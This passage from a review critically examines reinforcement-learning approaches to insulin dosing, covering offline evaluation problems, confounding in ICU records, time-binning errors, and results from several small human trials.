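| TD3-BC | 83.8% | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 78.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| SAC, offline | 71.4% | 0.8% | 16.1% |
| SAC, online | 69.4% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Random actions | 61.8% | 5.9% | 20.7% |
| The people's real records | 77.4% | 1.4% | 29.1% |

(Averages for 25 people. Variation is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean.)

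The difference between CQL-BC and TD3-BC was not statistically significant. Both had better results than the people's real records, but Khamesian and colleagues caution that those records, shown in the last row, are there for context because the other rows describe simulated days.

The row for random actions is a more serious reason for doubt. If the random policy picks each of its three actions equally often, it injects about eight times a day at an average of 8.5 units, or 68 units a day. The snacks and main meals would add up to about 415 g of carbohydrate, which needs roughly 40 units at a CR of 10.5. The other 28 units could lower glucose by about 1,000 mg/dL. Real people treated this way would have frequent, severe lows, but the predicted glucose was low only 5.9% of the time and varied less than the people's real glucose. Most likely, the predictor responds too weakly to insulin, and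 perhaps to food as well.

GLIMMER's training may contribute to this because the model learns to forecast only one hour ahead, when about a quarter of a dose has acted under the four-hour approximation. A predictor can therefore be quite accurate over an hour while underestimating the effect of the whole dose.

Khamesian and colleagues' plot of individual results shows that, with CQL-BC, 21 of the 25 people spent more than 70% of the time in range, the usual clinical target. The other four must have done much worse, because the standard deviation across people was 19.9 percentage points, compared with 11.5 in the real records. An average of 85.5% with that spread would fit, for example, 21 people at about 94% and four at about 40%. The advice would probably work badly for those four, since their results were poor even with a lenient predictor.

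The claim that GUIDE's advice resembles people's own habits also needs qualification. The researchers summarised each person's behaviour in six numbers: how often they ate and injected, the average amounts, and the average gaps between meals and between injections. They compared these with the policy's numbers using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists have similar proportions. CQL-BC averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical proportions.

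Cosine similarity can miss dangerous differences. For example, a person might eat five times a day at 40 g each time and inject six times at 5 units, with four-hour gaps. A policy with the same meals but 12 injections of 10 units, every two hours, gives four times as much bolus insulin. Unless the numbers are rescaled first, the cosine similarity is still 0.98, because 40 is much larger than the other numbers. Another of the researchers' measures is less reassuring, with the policy's numbers differing from the person's by 84% on average.

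### Testing the patient model itself

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, test glucose predictors more directly. They trained several predictors on data from virtual adults treated by a simulated commercial controller, then changed the insulin while keeping the patient, history and meals the same. The simulator computes the outcome of each change, so they could check whether a predictor got the effect right over the next four hours.

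When basal insulin changed, several predictors got the direction of the glucose change wrong in more than 90% of cases. They forecast higher glucose after an increase in insulin, or lower glucose after a decrease, as in the pump example above. Some did better with individual boluses, but when the researchers used the forecasts to choose doses, even these predictors often led to doses that carried more risk in the simulator. One of the models tested was trained with GLIMMER's method of scoring errors, but it was not GLIMMER's full implementation. GUIDE's predictors were also trained on data from people using automated pumps, so they should pass a test like this before anyone uses them to judge a policy.

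Tests on real records point to a related weakness. With alarms set to allow about two false warnings a day, the predictors warned of only 49.5% of lows that began within half an hour of a bolus, compared with 67.6% of other lows. The forecasts were therefore less reliable soon after a dose, when a dosing policy depends on them most.

A physiological model such as Deng and colleagues' should get the direction of an effect right but could still get its size wrong. For a real person, the best available check may be a past change in treatment. If a clinician lowered someone's CR in March, researchers could fit the model to the records up to February and see whether it predicts the glucose that followed. But one change gives only one comparison, and the clinician may have made it because the patient's needs had already shifted. Small, random changes in dose within limits set by a clinician would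 give clearer evidence, but the patient would have to accept some doses chosen only to test the model.

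## Learning insulin doses from hospital records

In intensive care, staff change a patient's insulin many times a day, so doses vary a lot in hospital records. But staff usually give more insulin for a reason, and the reason may not be in the record. An algorithm can then mistake the effect of a severe illness for the effect of a dose.

### Thousands of patients, a day or two each

Many of these patients don't have diabetes. Surgery and severe illness trigger stress hormones that raise glucose and weaken the effect of insulin. Staff usually infuse insulin continuously into a vein, at a rate in units per hour. They measure glucose at irregular times, often more frequently when they are worried.

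*Insulin4RL*, a public dataset released in June 2026, contains records from 12,209 patients who received such infusions. A typical treatment episode lasts 28 hours and includes 17 dosing decisions, far too few to learn one person's settings. An algorithm therefore pools records from thousands of patients and learns a single policy that sets the dose from a patient's recorded condition. Two patients with the same recorded numbers get the same dose, even if they respond to insulin very differently.

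### Sicker patients get more insulin

Van Steen, Rijkenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The association of intravenous insulin and glucose infusion with intensive care unit and hospital mortality*, studied 3,966 patients in an Amsterdam intensive care unit. Patients who died in the unit had received a median of 34.4 units of insulin a day, compared with 18.7 for survivors, but they had also been much sicker on admission. Average glucose was similar in the two groups, at about 142 and 149 mg/dL, so the sicker patients apparently needed more insulin to reach the same level.

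After the researchers adjusted for severity of illness and other factors, each extra 0.1 units of insulin per kilogram was still associated with 9% higher odds of death. They could not tell whether insulin caused harm or was only a marker of illness that the adjustment had missed.

This problem is called confounding. In the invented example below, 2,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half are severely ill in a way that only bedside staff can see. The table shows how many have a serious complication.

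| Insulin rate | Mildly ill | Severely ill | All patients in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units an hour | 6% of 800 | 30% of 200 | 10.8% |
| 6 units an hour | 4% of 200 | 24% of 800 | 20.0% |

The higher rate is better for both groups. But most of the patients who got it were severely ill, so in the records it seems almost twice as harmful as the lower rate. An algorithm without data on severity would give everyone 2 units. It would predict a fall in complications from the current 15.4% to 10.8%, but they would rise to 18%. More records of the same kind would make the algorithm's estimates more precise without correcting this error.

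If the reward depends on glucose instead of complications, the same hidden illness can make a large dose look safer than it is. Suppose one unit lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL in severely ill patients and by 25 mg/dL in the others, and that 95% of the patients who got 6 units at a glucose of 200 were severely ill. The average glucose after that dose is about 136, which looks fine. If the policy gives 6 units to a patient who also starts at 200 but is not severely ill, glucose falls to 50.

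Decisions to stop treatment can also mislead an algorithm. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that doctors withdraw treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care. If the records omit that context, a policy may learn to withdraw treatment from patients who could recover.

### When severity is in the records

Recording the severity of patients' illness helps but doesn't always solve the problem. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used records from 44,894 patients in South Korea to train policies that choose drugs to prevent further clots after a stroke. The inputs included detailed measures of stroke severity, and the reward depended mainly on disability three months later.

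The learned policy scored slightly higher than the doctors (by 0.0069) under fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from records. With an added penalty for early deterioration, the advantage rose to 0.0101 and was statistically significant (p = 0.0002). A standard check suggested that only a very strong unrecorded factor could account for this advantage.

Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant. Condition before treatment explained about 70% of the variation in disability, so even a small error in accounting for it could look like an effect of the drugs.

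The correction may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee puts that loss at no more than about 27%, compared with a 75% fall in the estimate. The standard check missed the problem because it tests for unrecorded factors, and this bias came from recorded severity that was built into the reward.

Correcting for factors that nobody recorded is harder. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) tests a correction in a simulated hospital where high-risk patients get aggressive treatment more often than others with the same recorded state. The corrected policy's return was only about 1.4% higher than the uncorrected policy's. The gain would depend on how strongly the hidden risk affected treatment.

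### What GLUCOSE learns from

The most detailed attempt to learn insulin doses from hospital records is GLUCOSE, which Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. It recommends an hourly insulin dose for the first day after heart surgery.

The researchers trained it on 5,228 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, and tested it on another 920. They validated it externally on 649 patients from eICU, a database covering 208 US hospitals. Only about 15% of the Boston patients had diabetes.

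Each hour, the policy receives more than 70 inputs, including glucose over the past four hours, blood pressure drugs, ventilation and an overall score for organ failure. One input is the recent change in glucose divided by the insulin dose, a rough measure of how the patient is responding. The policy can recommend up to 10 units an hour, in whole units.

The reward depends on glucose, g, in mg/dL:

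| Glucose | Reward for the hour |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | −1 |
| 70 to 140 | 3g/175 − 2.2 |
| 140 to 180 | 0.2 |
| 180 to 220 | 5.6 − 0.03g |
| 220 or above | −1 |

A further penalty of 0.001 times the square of the dose discourages large doses. It is small, at 0.1 for 10 units.

The reward is highest between 140 and 180 mg/dL, which matches the target commonly recommended for critically ill patients and leaves a wide margin above hypoglycaemia. But the penalty stops growing below 70 and above 220, so an hour at 40 gets the same reward as an hour at 69 or 230.

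### Learning the spread of outcomes

GLUCOSE builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of doses that do not appear in the records. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is after a dose, rather than only the average return, as ordinary Q-learning does.

Suppose a dose of 3 units always gives a return of −0.2, while a dose of 6 units gives a return of 0 in 95% of similar patients and −3 in the other 5%. The average return is −0.20 for 3 units and −0.15 for 6 units, so a policy that compares averages picks 6 units. A policy that compares the worst 5% of outcomes picks 3 units, because −0.2 is better than −3.

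The network learns this range as percentiles. For the 5th percentile, training penalises an estimate that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. This moves the estimate towards the value that about 5% of returns fall below. GLUCOSE uses an "implicit quantile network", which takes the percentile as an extra input, so one network can estimate any percentile.

Knowing the range protects patients only if the policy uses it to avoid doses with a bad worst case. Desman and colleagues argue that knowing the range helps with rare events such as hypoglycaemia, but they don't describe a rule for avoiding such doses. If GLUCOSE picks the dose with the best average, it would still pick 6 units in the example.

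The reward scores 40, 69 and 230 mg/dL all as −1, so the predicted range of returns can't distinguish a severe low from a mild one, or either from high glucose. The range describes how outcomes vary among similar patients in the records, so for a dose that nobody gave, the whole range is a guess, as the average would be in ordinary Q-learning.

### The estimated reward

Desman and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation to compare GLUCOSE with the treating clinicians.

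| Patients | GLUCOSE, estimated return | Clinicians' return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test (920) | 0.0 | −1.29 | 1.29 |
| External validation (649) | −0.63 | −1.02 | 0.39 |

The policy's advantage in the external patients was less than a third of its advantage in the internal test patients. Part of the drop may come from differences between hospitals, and part from how the researchers chose the policy. They trained 200 versions and kept the one with the best pessimistic estimate on the internal test patients, so the internal result has the same kind of selection error as the best of the 27 boxes.

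Random variation in which patients were in the test group would explain only a little of the drop. If the 200 estimates had independent errors of the size that the published interval implies, the best would be about 0.09 too high. But that interval leaves out errors in the value network, which could add to this. The external result is the fairer estimate because those patients' data were not used to make the choice.

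The returns are hard to translate into glucose levels. GLUCOSE uses a discount factor of 0.67, so each hour counts a third less than the one before. If the evaluation used the same factor, the first six hours carry about 91% of the weight, and the clinicians' return of −1.29 equals an average reward of about −0.43 an hour. A steady glucose level of either 201 or 104 mg/dL would give that reward.

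A glucose of 104 mg/dL is healthy. Average glucose in the external group was about 134 mg/dL, already below the 140 to 180 range that earned the best reward. Some of the estimated improvement may therefore come from letting healthy readings rise into that range. That could make lows less likely, but it wouldn't increase time in range. The largest disagreements between GLUCOSE and clinicians fit this explanation. They occurred at about 140 mg/dL, where clinicians in the internal group gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8.

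The researchers also report that patients spent the most time in range when the clinicians' doses matched GLUCOSE's recommendations. This is weak evidence because of confounding. If a patient's glucose stays at 150 all day, clinicians will probably give little or no insulin, GLUCOSE will probably recommend the same, and the patient will be in range. If another patient stays at 230 despite treatment, GLUCOSE may recommend more insulin than the clinicians gave. The given and recommended doses then differ and time in range is poor, whether or not the extra insulin would have been safe.

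### Doses compared with those of specialists

Desman and colleagues then compared GLUCOSE's doses with the average of those recommended by two senior endocrinologists, specialists in hormones and diabetes. Each endocrinologist recommended a dose for every hour of the first day for ten patients from each dataset.

In the internal patients, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the reference by an average of 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for the treating clinicians' doses. In the external patients, the differences were 1.90 units for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for the clinicians. Both results were statistically significant.

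The endocrinologists had seen each patient's complete record, including the doses given and the glucose levels that followed. The treating clinicians and GLUCOSE both had to choose doses without that information. This makes GLUCOSE's smaller error more impressive, but the reference is still two people's judgement in hindsight, not a dose known to work best. The average error also counts two units too many the same as two too few, although extra insulin is usually more dangerous.

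In a second comparison, six other clinicians recommended doses for the same 20 patients, also with the complete records.

| Who chose the doses | Average error, internal | Average error, external |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 units | 1.90 units |
| Senior intensive care doctors | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensive care doctors | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 | 2.28 |

None of the differences between GLUCOSE and the clinicians was statistically significant. With ten patients per dataset, only a large difference would have been.

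Finally, two more senior intensive care doctors rated all the dosing plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability without knowing their source. GLUCOSE scored as well as or better than every human group. The ten reviewers' initials all match names on the paper's author list, so the blinding matters, but independent reviewers would have been better.

None of these comparisons tests a full day of treatment by GLUCOSE, because the reviewers could judge each dose only against glucose levels that someone else's treatment had produced. Suppose a clinician gave 6 units and the patient's glucose fell from 180 to 110. At the next hour, GLUCOSE receives the 110 and sensibly recommends no insulin. If GLUCOSE had chosen the earlier dose, it might have given 2 units, and the patient's glucose might now be 160.

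The external patients were also only about 12% of those available. The researchers excluded 4,838 eICU patients because the records didn't give clear doses or times for insulin or blood pressure drugs, which left 649. GLUCOSE recommended similar doses for the excluded patients, but without reliable records of the insulin they received, nobody could estimate whether those doses would have worked.

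### Forcing records into fixed time steps

GLUCOSE works in steps of one hour, so the researchers had to sum or average each hour's data. This is temporal resampling, or "binning", which led to the over-optimistic estimates described in the previous section. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies that applied offline learning to healthcare and found that 43 used resampled data. Only three had tested their policies in a trial on people.

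Resampling can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a patient's average glucose is 150 mg/dL between 9:00 and 10:00. At 10:10 it reaches 220, and at 10:24 a nurse increases the insulin. With hourly blocks, the recommended method pairs the insulin given between 10:00 and 11:00 with the glucose from the hour before. It then looks as if the nurse increased the insulin at 150 and glucose rose to 220 as a result.

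Frost and colleagues looked for this pattern in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. Staff increased insulin after high glucose in 39,342 cases, a median of 14 minutes later, and reduced or stopped it after low glucose in 2,049 cases, a median of 8 minutes later. Resampling reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and wider time blocks reversed it more often. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a reading is equally likely at any point in the hour, a response 14 minutes later has a 46/60, or 77%, chance of falling in the same hour. With four-hour blocks, the chance is 94%.

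Pairing glucose and insulin from the same hour avoids this reversal, but then the policy's input can include glucose measured after the dose.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers ran a simulated trial with simglucose's 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. An online algorithm stood in for the clinician and set the basal insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers stopped its training early so the offline algorithms would have room to improve on it.

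This produced ten million 10-minute steps, equal to about 190 years of records, so a shortage of data can't explain the results. The researchers trained three algorithms: CQL; behavioural cloning, which only imitates the recorded doses; and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating values for doses outside the records. They trained each one on four versions of the data, then ran the resulting policies on the test patients.

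With the original timing, CQL and IQL clearly did better than the policy that had produced the records. Performance fell with two-hour blocks and fell further with four-hour blocks. All the policies trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the original policy, and they scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the original timing. (The scale sets a random policy at 0 and the best observed score at 1.)

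Training on time blocks also led to extreme glucose levels. A simulated run stopped early if glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600 mg/dL, and nearly every run did so with behavioural cloning on two- or four-hour blocks. CQL and IQL runs stopped early less often, but still tended to do so most when the policies were trained on blocks. Only policies trained on the original timing consistently increased time in range and reduced early stops.

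In the fourth version of the data, the researchers kept every 10-minute step but treated each one as a new decision, so a two-hour infusion looks like twelve separate choices. A policy trained on such data may rely on correcting a large dose ten minutes later, when in practice nobody will review it for two hours. CQL and IQL did better on this version than on the blocks, but only IQL improved on the original policy, and the improvement was modest.

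Fitted Q evaluation wrongly predicted large improvements for the policies trained on two- and four-hour blocks, as described in the previous section. A hospital could therefore have approved one of these policies for a trial because of its good score.

The effect may differ in size in a real hospital. The virtual patients had type 1 diabetes and weren't critically ill, and the timing of decisions was random, whereas hospital staff check more often when a patient is unstable. The simulation also didn't test one-hour blocks, so it doesn't show how much resampling affected GLUCOSE. But GLUCOSE's training data came from MIMIC-IV, where even short blocks often reversed the order of events.

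### Insulin4RL

Two of the same researchers built *Insulin4RL* to let others train policies on real records with their original timing. It contains 376,310 decisions from 13,652 treatment episodes in MIMIC-IV. The input for each decision is a list of up to 400 past events, such as test results, drugs and feeding, each with the time since it happened.

The dataset treats every glucose measurement as a decision point, because that is when a nurse or doctor would most likely ask for advice. The action is what staff did to the infusion from 5 minutes before the measurement to 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next measurement if that came sooner. They could leave the rate roughly unchanged, change it or stop the infusion. Counting "no change" as a decision lets an algorithm learn from the times when staff chose to wait, which hospital records normally omit. The dataset leaves out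 changes of more than 5.5 units an hour, which may include some responses to emergencies.

The researchers tested behavioural cloning, IQL and CQL. They trained two versions each of IQL and CQL, one that treats all gaps between decisions as equal and one that accounts for their length. The first multiplies future rewards by 0.95 at each decision. The second multiplies them by 0.999 for every minute, which gives a factor of 0.94 after an hour and 0.84 after three hours.

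Behavioural cloning predicted the staff's choices fairly well. It was best at predicting when they would stop the infusion and worst at predicting when they would leave it unchanged, perhaps because staff differ most in when they decide to wait. Every version of IQL and CQL scored higher than the staff's treatment under fitted Q evaluation, and IQL with actual time gaps scored highest.

These scores are estimates, and nobody has tested the policies on patients or in a simulator. Other problems also remain even when the timing is accurate. The researchers warn that fitted Q evaluation can be wrong about doses that are rare in the records, and that staff may act on things the records omit, such as how a patient looks. The data also come from a single US hospital, so a policy could learn that hospital's habits and work badly elsewhere.

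Low glucose is also rare in the data. Episodes average 0.4 readings below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL), or roughly 5,500 in total, about one for every 70 decisions, so an algorithm has much less evidence about how to prevent lows than about how to treat highs.

### Why a better ward average can hide harm to one patient

Even an estimate with none of these faults is an average over many patients. Suppose a new policy raises the return by 0.5 for 95% of patients and lowers it by 1.5 for the other 5%. The average improves by 0.4, about the same as GLUCOSE's estimated advantage in the external patients. Adding more patients narrows the confidence interval around 0.4, but the policy still leaves 5% of patients worse off.

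The estimates provide almost no evidence that GLUCOSE is safe for people with type 1 diabetes, because the test groups included too few of them to affect the averages much. The external group had two. There were 33 among all 6,148 Boston patients, so the internal test group of 920 probably had about five. If GLUCOSE lowered the return by 2 for each of those five, the internal group's average would fall by only about 0.01.

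Reporting results separately for known groups helps somewhat, and Desman and colleagues checked time in range by sex, race and diabetes. But the records may not show anything that the patients at risk have in common. In the earlier confounding example, the patients whose glucose fell to 50 had the same recorded state as those who needed the larger dose.

In hospitals, good average glucose control has already come with harm to some patients. A single-centre trial in 2001 found that using insulin to keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL reduced deaths in intensive care. Later randomised trials did not confirm the benefit, and *Diabetic status and the relation of the three domains of glycemic control* suggests that severe hypoglycaemia in the treated patients may be one reason.

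*Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient*, a review, gives figures from NICE-SUGAR, one of the largest of these trials. Of 6,026 patients, 45% had at least one episode of low blood glucose, and most of these patients were in the group with tighter control. Mortality was 23.5% among patients with no lows, 28.5% among those with a moderate low and 35.4% among those with a reading under 40 mg/dL. Confounding probably explains some of this difference too, because sicker patients have more lows, as *Severe and multiple hypoglycemic episodes are associated with increased risk of death* points out.

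The Seldonian test described earlier avoids relying on averages across patients by using months of one person's records, which a patient who spends a day in intensive care can't provide. Staff can partly make up for this by measuring glucose often and rejecting doses that look wrong for that patient. Desman and colleagues propose first running GLUCOSE without anyone acting on its recommendations. This would reveal obviously dangerous doses before a patient received them. For less obvious cases, staff would still see only what happened after the doses they chose.

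## Algorithms that adjust insulin in trials on people

Unlike records and simulators, a trial on people can provide real glucose readings that follow the algorithm's own doses. Several algorithms that adjust insulin have had such trials, but those with the longest trials don't use reinforcement learning. Those that do use it have so far had small feasibility studies or trials that have not yet reported results. None of these studies appears to have tested a policy learned offline from one person's records on that same person.

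### Retuning a pump every two weeks

The University of Virginia's Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) works alongside Control-IQ, a commercial hybrid closed-loop system. Control-IQ still depends on personal settings, such as the overnight basal rate, that someone has to keep up to date. UVA Health's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* notes that most people improve when they start using such a system and then level off at 70% to 75% time in range. The researchers theorise that users don't adapt well to how the system behaves.

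Every two weeks, ABC uses a "digital twin", a simulation matched to the person's metabolism, to look for better settings. The general method is to adjust the simulation until it reproduces the recorded glucose, then replay the same days with different settings to see which would have worked best. The person can also run these replays, for example to see what a lower overnight basal rate would have done.

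The twin has to simulate the pump's controller as well as the body. Suppose a person's programmed basal rate would deliver 1 unit too much overnight. That unit should lower glucose by 36 mg/dL, but Control-IQ may already be withholding most of it. Lowering the programmed rate to remove that unit would then change the actual dose very little, and a twin without the controller would overestimate the effect.

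ABC uses a model to search for good settings, and its published descriptions don't suggest that it uses reinforcement learning. As in offline learning, each search uses only past data. But ABC repeats the search with new data, so a mistake in one set of settings can show up in the next two weeks of readings.

The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry record *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)* describes the main trial, which enrolled 72 adults with type 1 diabetes and randomly assigned them to one of two sequences. One group used Control-IQ alone for two weeks, then added a module that only gave them information about their glucose for four weeks, then used the full ABC system for 16 weeks. The other group did the same stages in reverse order. Everyone knew which stage they were in.

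UVA Health reports that time in range rose from 72% to 77%, or about 72 more minutes a day, and that A1C fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. This is a useful gain for people who were already doing well, and the randomised order makes it stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the stages differed greatly in length, and people who had finished ABC may have kept some of its settings or habits during the later stages. The two-week and four-week stages were also too short for an A1C reading to reflect either one alone.

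The gain also can't be credited to any one part of the ABC stage, which combined new settings, simulations and information. An earlier pilot by Colmegna, McFadden and colleagues (2024), *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control*, gave all 30 participants automatic tuning for eight weeks, but gave only one of the two groups the information module. Time in range was 74.6% with the module and 73.8% without it, which was not a significant difference. Since everyone had the tuning, the pilot can't show how much the tuning helped.

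Two weeks is a short time to judge a change for one person. If daily time in range has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the difference in average time in range between two fortnights has a standard error of about 4.5 points, almost as large as the gain in the trial. A person could easily conclude that a good change had failed or that a bad one had worked.

The quality of the settings also depends on the quality of the twin. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, from October 2026, cites the ABC trial as a sign that this kind of simulation is moving towards clinical practice, and argues for testing whether a twin responds plausibly to insulin and food before anyone uses it to choose settings. Accurate glucose forecasts are not enough, for the reasons given earlier about models learned from one person's records.

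### A neural network that copies a controller

The same university has tested a "neural-net artificial pancreas". According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, the network implements an established model predictive controller. It is meant to give much the same doses with less computing. The network imitates the controller rather than using reinforcement learning, and it isn't meant to find a better treatment.

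Fifteen adults used the network and the original controller in random order. The trial's consent form, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), describes hotel stays of about 20 hours, with the same dinner and breakfast each time and no carbohydrate snacks except to treat low glucose. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the original controller. The University of Virginia's page *Diabetes Technology* reports that the network needed much less computing power, which could let it run on a device as limited as an insulin pump.

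The comparison fits the purpose, since a good copy should match the original. But glucose is far easier to control during one night with fixed meals than in ordinary life. When six adults later used a miniature neural network controller for a week at home, time in range was 66.4%, compared with 63.3% during a week of usual care. Six people are too few to show whether the 3-point difference was real, but both figures are lower than those from the hotel sessions, which suggests how much of ordinary life those sessions left out.

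### Reinforcement learning in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that uses reinforcement learning to adjust insulin in type 2 diabetes. Its policy learns by interacting with a model of patients, so it makes its early mistakes on the model. However, it can also learn to exploit the model's errors.

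The researchers first compared RL-DITR's insulin recommendations for hospital patients with those of doctors. The system's average error was 1.18 units, and it did better than junior and intermediate-level doctors. They then tried it in 16 patients with type 2 diabetes, who did not know how their doses were chosen. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (200 to 155 mg/dL). No patient had severely low glucose, or high glucose with ketosis (a build-up of acids that can follow a lack of insulin).

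The trial had no comparison group, which makes the fall in glucose hard to interpret. Patients who receive regular meals and close attention in hospital often improve anyway, and a doctor adjusting insulin would also have tried to lower a glucose level of 200. The trial shows that staff could use the system on a few patients without obvious serious harm. It is weaker evidence about type 1 diabetes, because many people with type 2 still make some of their own insulin and are less prone to severely low glucose. The researchers call for larger and more varied trials.

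### An adviser that keeps learning

The University of Bern's Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor (ABBA) learns while people use it. The original version, described in *A Dual Mode Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2018), suggests a daily basal rate and mealtime doses based on the previous day's glucose. It accepts continuous sensor readings or occasional fingerstick readings. Its developers tested this version on 100 virtual adults.

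In *Personalized Insulin Adjustment With Reinforcement Learning*, Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues also tested a newer version in simulation. This version uses an "actor-critic" method. The actor is the policy that recommends doses, and the critic estimates how well the policy is doing. If glucose has often been low, the critic's estimate gets worse, and the algorithm shifts the actor towards smaller doses. The method is "model-free", meaning it doesn't use a model of the body to forecast glucose.

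This is online learning, but it is much less risky than using an untrained policy if the adviser starts from doses that already suit the person and changes them gradually. The adviser also has to avoid reacting strongly to a single day, because low blood glucose may result from exercise or a miscounted meal instead of the dose.

The Bern group's page *AI for personalized diabetes management* (ARTORG Center) reports a first feasibility study of ABBA in adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin, and describes the results as supporting further trials. A feasibility study mainly tests whether people can use a system without serious problems, so these results are not evidence that ABBA improves glucose levels. ARTORG Center's *Adaptive Diabetes Management* reports that a larger study at several centres is under way.

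The review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* mentions an early test of reinforcement learning for setting insulin doses for high-fat meals followed by aerobic exercise. This use is promising because fat delays the rise in glucose while exercise strengthens insulin's effect, and the bolus formula accounts for neither. The review still describes such methods as research tools, not part of routine care.

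### Dosing for meals that nobody announces

The University of Virginia is also testing reinforcement learning in a fully automated system called AIDANET. Users don't have to announce meals, so the controller has to detect them from the rise in glucose, by which time the insulin is already late. To compensate, a "bolus priming" system gives a larger dose as soon as the rise looks like a meal.

Deciding whether to give a priming dose is difficult because glucose can also rise fast without a meal. If someone at 60 mg/dL takes 15 g of sugar, their glucose may rise quickly to 100 mg/dL, and a priming dose could then cause a second low. The system also has to set the dose without a carbohydrate count, and the meal could contain 20 g or 100 g.

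ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a randomised crossover trial comparing AIDANET with and without a priming system trained by reinforcement learning. Tundra Space's entry under the same title lists a planned enrolment of 16 adults between February and July 2025. It isn't clear whether the priming system was trained on patients' records or in a simulator.

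Participants use the original AIDANET at home for a week, spend three days in a hotel, and then use the version with learned priming at home for another week, according to TrialX's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*. Syfrah lists the main outcome as time in range during 18-hour hotel sessions. The two weeks at home always come in the same order, so comparing them can't separate the effect of priming from that of practice.

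No results seem to have been published yet, but the university has planned a longer study. AI Analytics' *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* lists 50 participants, who are to spend two weeks on a hybrid closed loop, two on AIDANET and four on AIDANET with AI priming. The study was due to run from May 2026 to April 2027.

### Advice for people who inject insulin

People who inject insulin have no pump to correct a bad dose during the night, so they might gain more from better settings than pump users would. They have taken part in some of the better-controlled trials of dosing advice, although most of the algorithms tested don't use reinforcement learning.

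In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) at McGill University in Montreal report a 12-week randomised trial of an app that adjusts basal and mealtime doses. Both groups used the app, but it updated the settings every week for one group and kept the prescribed settings for the other. The algorithm is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each setting and narrows that range as data arrive. Giving both groups the app was a good choice, because having an app can itself change how people treat themselves.

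Results for other advisers are mixed. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, covers two randomised trials:

| Trial | People | Treatment | Duration | Result for time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisio and colleagues | 80 | Injections | 3 months | No significant improvement |
| Nimri and colleagues | 122 | Pump | 6 months | Not inferior to intensive adjustment by doctors |

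The second result is encouraging because intensive adjustment by doctors is a demanding comparison, and an algorithm that matches it could help people who rarely see a specialist. More recently, *A digital twin-enhanced decision support system improves time-in-range in type 1 diabetes* (2025) reported a gain in a randomised trial of another adviser that uses digital twins.

A trial of ABC4D, a bolus calculator that adapts doses using similar past cases, shows how users' doubts can affect the outcome. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the analysis included 33 people, who used ABC4D and an ordinary calculator for 12 weeks each. Time in range during the day rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the ordinary calculator, but the difference was not significant. People accepted 78.7% of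 ABC4D's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and they also reduced ABC4D's suggested doses by more.

The trial therefore measured ABC4D as people used it, which is what matters to a clinic, but it can't show whether the doses they rejected would have helped. Some users may have been right to refuse a dose, and others may have refused a good one because it was unfamiliar.

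### What a trial without severe lows can show

Reports of these trials often mention that nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. How reassuring this is depends on how many people took part and for how long.

Suppose severe lows happen independently at an average rate of λ per person per month. The probability of seeing none in n patient-months is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the monthly rate is:

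λ = 3/n

The table applies this to the Virginia studies. It shows the yearly upper limit if nobody had a severe low, which is the most reassuring result each study could give.

| Study | People and time | Patient-months | Upper limit per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network in a hotel | 15 for 20 hours | 0.4 | 88 |
| Bolus priming at home (planned) | 16 for 1 week | 3.7 | 10 |
| Longer bolus priming study (planned) | 50 for 4 weeks | 46 | 0.8 |
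| ABC pilot | 30 for 8 weeks | 55 | 0.7 |
| Main ABC trial | 72 for 16 weeks | 265 | 0.14 |

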